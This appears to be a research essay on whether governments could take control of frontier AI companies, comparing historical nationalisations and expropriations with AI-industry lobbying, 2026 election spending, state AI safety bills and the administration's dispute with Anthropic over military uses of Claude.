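American atomic energy began as government property. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion of public money. Private companies built and ran many of its plants under government contract. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into a peacetime monopoly. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It put a commission of five civilians in charge. The Act also banned private patents on atomic weapons and on the production of fissionable material, and provided compensation for anyone who already held one.

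The main fight in Washington was over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. Business groups objected to the patent rules, but few companies had anything else to lose. No private firm owned a reactor, and there was no civilian market for atomic power. The contractors went on earning fees while the government bore the risk. Congress did not have to take the technology from companies, because they had not put their own capital into it.

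By the early 1950s, electricity and chemical companies wanted a share in atomic power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own reactors under a government licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Investors were still cautious because a serious accident could have bankrupted them. The companies were willing to own reactors once Congress shifted the worst of the risk to the public in 1957, by limiting their liability and promising up to $500 million of public money per accident on top of private insurance.

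Although the state held a monopoly, the public did not control it. Secrecy laws kept citizens from learning most of what the commission did, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it, so voters had little basis for judging either body.

Taking over frontier AI would be harder than establishing the 1946 monopoly on atomic energy, because private investors have paid for the leading laboratories and millions of customers use their products. Fissionable material was also scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Advanced chips are a closer parallel, because few companies can produce them. The precedent is therefore weak support for taking over an existing company, and better support for funding a new public laboratory, which would have no owners to buy out.

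### Why some owners won

Britain supplies three results rather than one, because coal, steel and sugar turned out so differently.

| Case | Compensation | Public support for the change | Owners' unity | Could owners wait? | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank | Shareholders kept their capital but lost the charter | Strong in the 1832 election, though Congress was divided | Low, since state banks backed Jackson | No, the charter expired in 1836 | Jackson |
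| British coal | About £165 million for the collieries | Strong | Low | No, the opposition accepted the change | The government |
| British steel | Based on stock-market value | Lukewarm | High | Yes | The owners, until 1967 |
| British sugar | None set, as no bill appeared | Weak | High, since one company dominated | Yes | The owners |
| Swedish funds | None in the 1976 plan, market price under the 1983 law | Weak | High | Yes | The owners |
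| US atomic energy | For existing patents | Strong for some form of public control | Few owners to unite | They had little to wait for | The government, which later admitted private firms |

Coal and steel owners both received compensation, but only the steel owners kept fighting, so compensation does not explain the difference. Kalecki's claim that business leaders value authority as well as profit would explain some of it. But steel also had better prospects than coal, so its owners may have thought the price was too low.

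The chance of a friendlier government fits the results better than unity does. The steel companies and the Swedish employers both lost the vote in parliament, then got their way when the other party took office. Biddle had a deadline, and the coal owners had no major party ready to restore their mines. However, the two factors tend to occur together because a united industry can more easily win a party's support, and six results from three countries are too few to separate them.

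American AI companies could usually wait out a government that tried to take them over. A president serves for four years, control of Congress can change after two, and lawsuits can take up much of that time. If AI also makes the owners stronger each year, they would gain more by waiting than the steelmakers did. A government that expects to lose office has reason to choose a takeover that its successor cannot reverse, which is the kind owners have the most reason to fight.

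## History: disputes over ownership that ended in force

Governments have taken over foreign companies hundreds of times since 1950, and few of those takeovers led to a coup or an invasion. Ownership disputes that ended in violence include those over slavery in the United States, Iranian oil and Chilean copper. The East India Company had its own army but gave way to Parliament without fighting.

### How rare force has been

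The political scientist Stephen Kobrin compiled the standard count of government takeovers of foreign firms in developing countries. He counted a government's seizures in one industry in one year as a single act, so that 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka would not outweigh one huge oil company in Peru. For 1960 to 1976 he found 511 acts covering 1,535 firms. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, put the total for 1960 to 1985 at 598 acts, which peaked in the 1970s and fell steeply after 1979.

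Coups on behalf of a company were much rarer. O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* identifies 64 secret American efforts to change or choose another country's government between 1947 and 1989, most of which failed. American companies had little at stake in most of the target countries in Europe, Africa and Asia. People who argue that Washington overthrew governments to protect business usually cite Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. Washington did not try to overthrow Mexico's government when it nationalised American oil companies in 1938.

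Open invasion was even rarer. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after it nationalised the Suez Canal Company, but American pressure made them withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal.

These counts use different units, so they do not give an exact rate. Even if ten of the 598 acts had led to a coup or an invasion, the rate would be under 2%. The rate was probably higher for large, politically important industries, and a frontier AI company would be in that group.

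Force came before an expropriation more often than after it. Kennedy found that just 28 governments carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation. Nineteen of the 28 had gained power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and leaders who have just overthrown a government see little reason to honour its contracts.

Esberg and Perlman's *Covert Confiscation* studied expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 2014 and found that governments facing stronger political checks relied less on the most direct and overt methods. If the same holds in rich democracies, an elected government would be more likely to pressure an AI company through licences and contracts than to seize it.

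Many owners also had a government that helped them recover their money. According to Maurer's *The Empire Trap*, US sanctions or covert action got American investors at least the market value of their property in almost every case. International arbitration later gave US presidents an excuse not to intervene. Government takeovers increased again from the mid-1990s, especially in mining and oil, although they remained less common than in the 1970s. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* had predicted that they would stay rare because many developing countries had begun to protect foreign investors and sell state companies.

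Most of this record concerns foreign firms in poorer countries. An American company in a dispute with Peru could ask the US government for help, but an American AI company whose dispute is with the US government has no stronger government to turn to.

### Slavery in the British Empire and the United States

Britain ended slavery in most of its empire by paying the owners, while the United States ended it through a civil war. The two cases can show when owners will accept money for giving up a source of wealth and power. The comparison with AI is limited to that question, because slaveholders held human beings by violence, and British compensation rewarded them for it while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

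Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 gave slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. Official valuers had priced the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the cash covered less than half. Owners also received unpaid labour, because the Act forced most of the people it freed to keep working for them as "apprentices". Parliament had meant this to last up to six years, but protests in Britain and the Caribbean ended it in 1838.

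Some planters in Jamaica had talked of leaving the Empire and joining the United States, but they depended too much on Britain to do it. Enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one, and the planters needed British troops, who had just put down a revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people in the winter of 1831–32. They also needed the British tariffs that favoured their sugar. Their allies had lost seats in Parliament through the Reform Act of 1832, and abolitionists collected more than a million signatures on petitions in 1833. The planters did better by bargaining over how much they would be compensated for emancipation.

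American slaveholders had far more wealth at stake and far more power to defend it.

| | Britain, 1833 | United States, 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| People enslaved | About 800,000 | Nearly 4 million |
| Price that owners or officials put on them | About £45 million | About $3 billion |
| That price compared with central government spending | Slightly less than one year's | Nearly 50 years' |
| Force available to owners | Colonial militias that relied on British troops | State governments with their own militias |

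Abraham Lincoln won the election of November 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories. He said he had no right to abolish it where it already existed. Seven states left the Union before he took office in March 1861. Congress tried to reassure them by approving a constitutional amendment that would have protected slavery in the states permanently, but none of them came back.

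Congress had not offered the slaveholders money, and Lincoln's later attempts suggest that they would have refused it. In late 1861 he drafted a plan to buy the freedom of everyone enslaved in Delaware, a loyal state with fewer than 1,800 enslaved people. Its legislature would not adopt the plan. The next March he calculated that 87 days of war spending would pay for every enslaved person in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia, at $400 each. Most of the border states' congressmen rejected compensation. It succeeded only in the District of Columbia, where Congress governed directly and the owners had no state government to help them resist. About 3,100 people there gained their freedom in 1862.

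By one common estimate, the Civil War's direct costs to both sides exceeded $6 billion, about twice the price of compensating slave owners, and it killed at least 620,000 soldiers. In Fearon's terms, many possible deals would have left both sides better off than war. But many Southern leaders expected a short war or none. They also faced a commitment problem. The number of free states was growing, and Lincoln's promises could not bind a later Congress in which the South had fewer votes, so seceding at once looked safer than waiting. Slavery also gave owners authority over Southern politics, and white supremacy gave many white Southerners who owned no slaves a reason to fight for it.

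AI company owners who expect to grow stronger have the opposite incentive, to wait. The price of buying them out is also closer to the British case. At their latest valuations, Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI were together worth about $5 trillion, or eight to nine months of US federal spending. A buyout would require enormous borrowing, but it is not out of reach in the way compensation was for the American government in 1860.

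### Iran, 1951 to 1953

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, ran Iran's oil industry and the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. The British government owned a majority of its shares and was one of the states that later used force. In 1950 the company paid roughly three times as much in British tax as it paid to Iran.

Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry in March 1951. Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister a few weeks later. The nationalisation law set aside up to a quarter of oil revenue for compensation. Iran and Britain disagreed about whether the company should be paid only for its property or also for decades of lost profits. They also disagreed about who would manage the industry, and Britain was more willing to give up legal title than control.

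The company withdrew its staff and tankers and threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil. The other large oil companies stayed away. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. The boycott worked because oil from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq replaced Iran's, so Iran lost its main export with little harm to its former customers.

If an AI company cut off a country, competition would help the country instead, because it would be the customer.

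The boycott did not remove Mossadegh. Britain considered an invasion in 1951 but dropped the idea when President Harry Truman opposed it. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, agreed to a joint coup. The CIA and British intelligence planned it, paid newspapers, politicians and crowd organisers, and worked with officers loyal to the shah. A first attempt failed in mid-August 1953. A few days later, Iranian crowds and army units took control of Tehran in fighting that killed a few hundred people.

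Historians dispute how much oil had to do with the American decision. *Instruments of Statecraft* treats the coup as a consequence of the expropriation. O'Rourke gives more weight to security, pointing out that US officials had been willing to accept nationalisation as long as the two sides negotiated a settlement. Officials feared that disorder would help Iran's communist party. These explanations overlap, because the boycott caused some of the disorder that alarmed officials.

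Mossadegh had also lost some support at home, including several allies. In August 1953 he dissolved parliament after a referendum in which yes and no voters had to use separate polling places. The coup still replaced a government chosen by Iran's parliament with a monarch's increasingly personal rule.

In 1954 Iran kept legal title to its oil, but a group of foreign companies took control of production. Anglo-Iranian did not regain its monopoly. It received 40% of the group, and five companies from the United States, the country that had helped it, received another 40%.

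### Chile, 1970 to 1973

Salvador Allende, a socialist, won about 36% of the vote in Chile's presidential election of September 1970. Because nobody had a majority, Congress had to confirm the winner. The American company International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) owned 70% of Chile's telephone company and expected Allende to nationalise it.

Before the election, ITT's chief executive, Harold Geneen, had offered the CIA money to support a conservative candidate. The CIA declined to handle the money but advised ITT on how it could pass funds to the candidate on its own. After the election, ITT offered up to $1 million to help keep Allende out of office, but the CIA did not take it. Later that month, a CIA official asked ITT to help damage Chile's economy, such as by getting other companies to delay credit and deliveries. ITT refused because its executives thought the plan would not work.

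President Richard Nixon had already ordered the CIA to stop Allende from taking office. The main obstacle to a coup was the army's commander, General René Schneider, who insisted that the military respect the constitution. CIA officers encouraged plots to kidnap him. In October a group of plotters shot him, and he died three days later. The attack strengthened support for a constitutional handover, and Congress confirmed Allende.

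In July 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the large copper mines, with even President Allende's conservative opponents in favour. The dispute was over compensation. Allende deducted what he considered excess profits from earlier years, which left the two largest companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, with nothing. The US government cut back loans to Chile, and Kennecott asked European courts to seize shipments of Chilean copper.

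Owners in Chile could do immediate damage by stopping work. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike after President Salvador Allende's government planned a state trucking company in the far south. Shopkeepers, doctors and other professionals joined them. The strike ended after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, which drew the army further into politics. The truck owners stopped work again in July 1973 and were still on strike when the armed forces seized power on 11 September.

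There are several competing explanations for the coup:

- American pressure made Chile's shortages worse and kept the opposition well funded. The CIA spent about $8 million in Chile between the 1970 election and the coup, and some of the private groups it funded supported the strikers. A US Senate investigation found no evidence that the United States took a direct part in the coup itself.
- Allende's own policies did great damage. His government raised wages, held down prices and printed money to cover its deficits, and inflation reached several hundred per cent.
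- Politics had become deadlocked. Allende's coalition won about 44% in the legislative elections of March 1973, too little to govern securely and too much for the opposition to remove him legally. In August the lower house accused him of breaking the constitution, and many officers took this as permission to act.

Kennedy compares Allende with João Goulart of Brazil, Juan Perón of Argentina and Víctor Paz of Bolivia. All three shared Allende's interest in state ownership, and their armed forces also deferred to them at first. None seized foreign investment across the whole economy as Allende did, yet coups removed all three. This makes it harder to argue that taking foreign property was the decisive cause of Chile's coup. It does not rule out a role for domestic owners, who had reasons to fear all four leaders.

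ITT's influence on the coup is also doubtful. O'Rourke quotes a private conversation in which Henry Kissinger told Nixon, whom he advised, that they had never done anything for the company, though Kissinger was hardly a neutral witness. O'Rourke also cites research by Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu, who found that shares in partly nationalised American companies rose when the US government authorised or carried out coups. Investors evidently expected to gain from the coups. This gave companies a reason to lobby for intervention, but it does not prove that lobbying caused it.

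The new dictatorship killed or abducted more than 3,000 people and lasted until 1990. It was friendly to the copper companies and paid them compensation, but it kept the nationalised mines in state hands because the army also valued the copper revenue.

### The East India Company

The East India Company was better equipped to fight a state than any other private company. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites it as a firm with its own army, government and taxes. In the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Yet over 85 years the British Parliament took away its trade, its territory and its army.

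Parliament got its chance to intervene in 1772, when the East India Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. Each later step took away only part of what the owners had, so they still had something to protect.

| Year | What Parliament took | What the owners kept or received |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Supervision of the government in Bengal, and a limit on dividends | A loan of £1.4 million, and the company's trade |
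| 1784 | The final say over political and military policy | Trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | The monopoly on most trade with India | The monopoly on tea and on trade with China |
| 1833 | All remaining trade | A fixed dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian revenue |
| 1858 | The government of India and the army | The dividend, until the state redeemed the shares in 1874 |

In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed handing control of the East India Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill, and King George III let members of the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill. William Pitt, the next prime minister, negotiated with the company and passed a milder law in 1784.

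An armed revolt would have made little sense. The soldiers were in India, several months away by sea, while the directors and most shareholders lived in Britain with their families and property. The officers were British subjects, and many hoped to go home rich. The company also relied on the Royal Navy for protection against France, and only the British state could renew the charter that gave it a legal monopoly. Many shareholders sat in Parliament and could defend their interests there. The change was also slow and, as in Powell's account of gradual concessions, no single step took enough from the owners to justify a fight.

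The East India Company's own soldiers were a greater threat to it than Parliament. Much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and British forces took more than a year to defeat the uprising. Parliament then ended the company's rule. When the Crown took over the company's European regiments without asking the men to re-enlist, many protested, and about 10,000 accepted a discharge. A government that took over an AI laboratory could lose staff in the same way, even if the owners cooperated.

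In 1858, power over India passed from the East India Company's shareholders to the British state, and Indian taxpayers continued to fund the shareholders' dividend. The transfer did not bring democratic control, because the people the company had governed still had no vote in Parliament.

### Who supplied the force

Owners relied on existing governments or armies to use force for them. In the American South, owners led the governments themselves. In Iran and Chile, they depended on soldiers and foreign officials who had their own aims, which is partly why the companies recovered less than they had lost.

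| Dispute | Who used force on the owners' side | What the owners did | What the owners ended up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| American slavery | Southern state governments and the Confederate army | Led those governments | Defeat and no compensation, except in the District of Columbia |
| Iranian oil | Iranian officers, with British and American help | Organised a boycott | 40% of a new group of companies |
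| Chilean copper and industry | The Chilean armed forces | Withheld services, sued and funded opponents | Compensation, but not the copper mines |
| East India Company | Nobody | Lobbied Parliament | Dividends until 1874 |

Honduras is an exception. *A dispatch from the banana wars* (Sen, 2024) retells a colourful 1933 Fortune article about Samuel Zemurray, owner of the Cuyamel Fruit Company. In 1910 Honduras and the United States were negotiating a treaty under which American bankers would lend to Honduras and collect repayment from its customs duties. Zemurray was importing railway material and did not want to pay those duties, so he backed an expedition by a former president, Manuel Bonilla, and two American mercenaries. They sailed from New Orleans in a converted yacht and shot their way past the port defences, and the capital fell without a battle. Bonilla became president again and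 gave Zemurray the concessions he wanted.

Zemurray could buy enough force because Honduras had so little. No AI company could buy enough to overpower the United States, though a small country might be vulnerable. An alliance with a state government would not help much either, because the president can take command of a governor's National Guard troops, and no state could supply all the chips, money and staff an AI company needs.

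Autonomous weapons could make Zemurray's method work against stronger countries, because an owner would need fewer men willing to fight. Singh and Reuel suggest that states could limit private development and export of such weapons to protect their monopoly on force. That would stop a private army, but not a president or general who used the state's own machines for an owner's benefit. In 1970, General Schneider was an obstacle to the plotters in Chile because soldiers would follow his orders to respect the constitution. Plotters would not face that obstacle if they had the access codes to machines that obeyed whoever held them.

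Cyberattacks resemble the Iranian boycott and the Chilean truck strike. They can stop a country's ports, banks or fuel supply, and would work faster than a boycott or strike, but to replace the government someone must still occupy the ministries and get officials to obey. A company that attacked its own government this way would most likely create an emergency that the army or a foreign power could exploit, and whoever took charge might not leave the company in private hands.

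## Observation: company money in elections and lawmaking

AI companies and their investors have fought over regulation by lawful means: public argument, lobbying, election money and lawsuits. They have also fought each other, because some want more regulation.

Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates as long as they do not give candidates money or plan the advertising with them. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a nonprofit that gives to one can often keep its own donors secret. Direct gifts to candidates are much smaller because the law caps them. Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker, lists $108,887 from AI companies and executives for House Speaker Mike Johnson.

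### Two rival networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced funding. According to Fortune (2025), the group planned to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It wants a single federal AI law that would override stricter state laws.

Four people gave more than nine-tenths of the money that the super PACs in the Leading the Future network reported raising. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them.

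The Leading the Future network spends on Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and on Republicans through the super PAC American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

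Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). The Intercept investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic had given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it went to elections. Such a condition may make little difference, because paying for a group's other work leaves it more money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave the network $1 million.

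Meta and Google concentrated their election spending on state races. By August 2026, the AI industry had put more than $20 million into these races, most of it from those two companies, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Published totals differ mainly because they count different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses White's tracker, while *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses the publication Transformer's. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also counts money from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports Leading the Future's own claim about its fundraising.

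| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised by April 2026 | Axios |
| $80.8 million | Money that Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising | Citation Needed |
| $37.6 million | Their spending for or against candidates, in 50 federal races | Citation Needed |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |
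| $72.3 million | Spending by all AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups together | White |

Leading the Future spent about $10 million of its $37.6 million on the general election. If the primary total in the table is right, Public First therefore spent roughly $23 million in the primaries.

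Gage attributes $27.9 million in spending to pro-industry groups and $44.4 million to groups that favour regulation. White's tracker shows Leading the Future alone spending almost $10 million more than Gage's figure for the whole pro-industry side. White's figure would make the two sides' totals much closer, but groups that favour regulation clearly spent heavily too.

### The New York 12th district

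Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. In 2025 he entered the race for an open seat in Congress covering part of Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary would in effect decide the election. Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the network's total spending on candidates and nearly all of its spending to oppose them. Its ads attacked his earlier work for Palantir because immigration authorities used the company's software. Yet The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers.

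Stan puts Public First's spending in support of Bores at about $15 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies a figure closer to $13 million. Under either figure, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

He finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the RAISE Act without electing an opponent of regulation. Public First also lost. The head of a technology trade group told Fortune (2026) that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

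The result does not show whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted one advocate who thought Leading the Future knew the attacks had not, because it had kept quiet about his loss. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

An $8 million attack could still frighten legislators elsewhere, whatever its effect in Manhattan. But Illinois legislators still passed a bill on frontier AI safety in 2026. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He criticised AI money while campaigning for the state Senate, and he won.

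### Why a high win rate proves little

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for theirs, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Lieu is a California Democrat. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won.

A political group can build a winning record by backing candidates who would win without its help. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake's spokesman counted 86 wins in 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same 74 favourites and chose by coin toss in the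 other 18 races would expect to win 83 of 92, or 90%, even if its spending changed no votes.

Donors may still benefit from supporting a favourite if the winner later takes their calls. But legislators cannot infer what voters think about AI from the favourite's win, especially since most of the advertising did not mention AI. In Texas, American Mission promoted a congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior". In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups ran advertisements promising to fight President Trump, Fortune (2026) reported in March.

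Leading the Future avoided most close races in the general election of 3 November. The close race it spent the most on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, a Republican. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Estimates of the AI money spent supporting her range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. The network finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

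Groups that wanted more regulation did better. According to Gage, all 11 candidates opposed by two such groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. This record calls for the same caution as Fairshake's. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) described Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million campaign against Republican senators in Ohio and Kansas. Both lost, but they might have lost anyway because Democrats took control of Congress in that election. Public First also spent $960,000 on the primary of the Republican it supported in Alabama's 2nd district, who later lost.

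Voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. People may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, so these votes are weak evidence of who they think should control AI. The votes do show that citizens can obstruct the industry's physical expansion without waiting for Congress.

In 2024, Fairshake, a political group funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost and Fairshake took the credit, though he might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. In July 2025, Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to ordinary currencies. Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him.

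White thinks that much of Fairshake's influence came from lawmakers' fear of it, which Brown's return has reduced. AI's owners also faced worse conditions for a campaign like the one in 2024. Cryptocurrency donors largely agreed on what they wanted then, and few voters cared enough about the subject to object. AI donors disagreed with each other, which fits the argument about divided owners, and many voters had strong opinions about data centres and jobs.

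### Three state bills

Companies got more from lobbying over the wording of state laws than from elections. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and to keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. In a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments and won several. Legislators dropped a proposed regulatory agency and limited the state's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed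 its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the theory of structural power predicts that a governor would worry about losing such firms. But he also objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

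Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. The final law allows this in part, by letting companies report incidents under federal rules that the state accepts as equivalent.

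New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade groups lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 by removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the law, while asking for a federal one.

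Both states dropped the rule that could have kept a model off the market but retained the duty to disclose, so owners still decided what to train and when to release it. This fits Kalecki's claim that owners defend their authority more fiercely than their profits, since publishing a safety plan takes away little of either. Legislators may also have had their own doubts about the bans, because there is no agreed way to measure an unreasonable risk.

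None of the three bills would have transferred ownership of a company, and lobbying got the companies much of what they wanted. The companies' conduct therefore shows how owners resist moderate rules while lawful methods still work, but it is not evidence of what they would do if a legislature voted to take control of their systems and the courts upheld the vote.

### Whether federal law will override the states

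Companies that could not stop every state bill asked the federal government to override state laws, which is called preemption. Their main argument is that obeying many different state laws is expensive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about growth.

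Congress has not agreed to block state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In November, Republican lawmakers tried to revive the idea (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

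Here the president sided with much of the industry against state legislatures and nearly all of the Senate. His power to override state laws is in dispute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can do so without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

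Lawsuits can change a law before a judge rules. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill that month, but he signed it.

The leading proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they published a draft whose limits on state law would have expired after three years, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly independent audits, and bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas. According to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill targets SB 53, the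 RAISE Act and the Illinois bill.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the government a power that companies had kept out of the California and New York laws. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Companies could challenge either order in court. This would be real public authority over whether an AI system runs, but an official who answers to the president would hold it, and state legislatures would lose some of their own authority.

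Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards, considered the bill an improvement on the June draft but objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new Congress, with a Democratic majority in the House, will take up the question that month. If it adopts Trahan's change, states could try again to pass the bans on dangerous models that California's governor vetoed and New York's legislators dropped.

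## Observation: government orders to AI companies in 2026

In 2026, while legislators argued over disclosure rules, the Trump administration used existing laws against a single company, Anthropic. In February it tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business because the company would not allow two military uses of Claude, and Anthropic took the dispute to court. In June the administration issued an order that Anthropic obeyed, which led it to switch off its newest models.

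### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, recounts this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and fires without a human decision. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

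In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon by itself. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

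The department's wording would let the military use Claude for anything the law allowed, while Anthropic's would add limits set by the company. The difference matters most where the law is out of date, as Amodei believed it was on surveillance.

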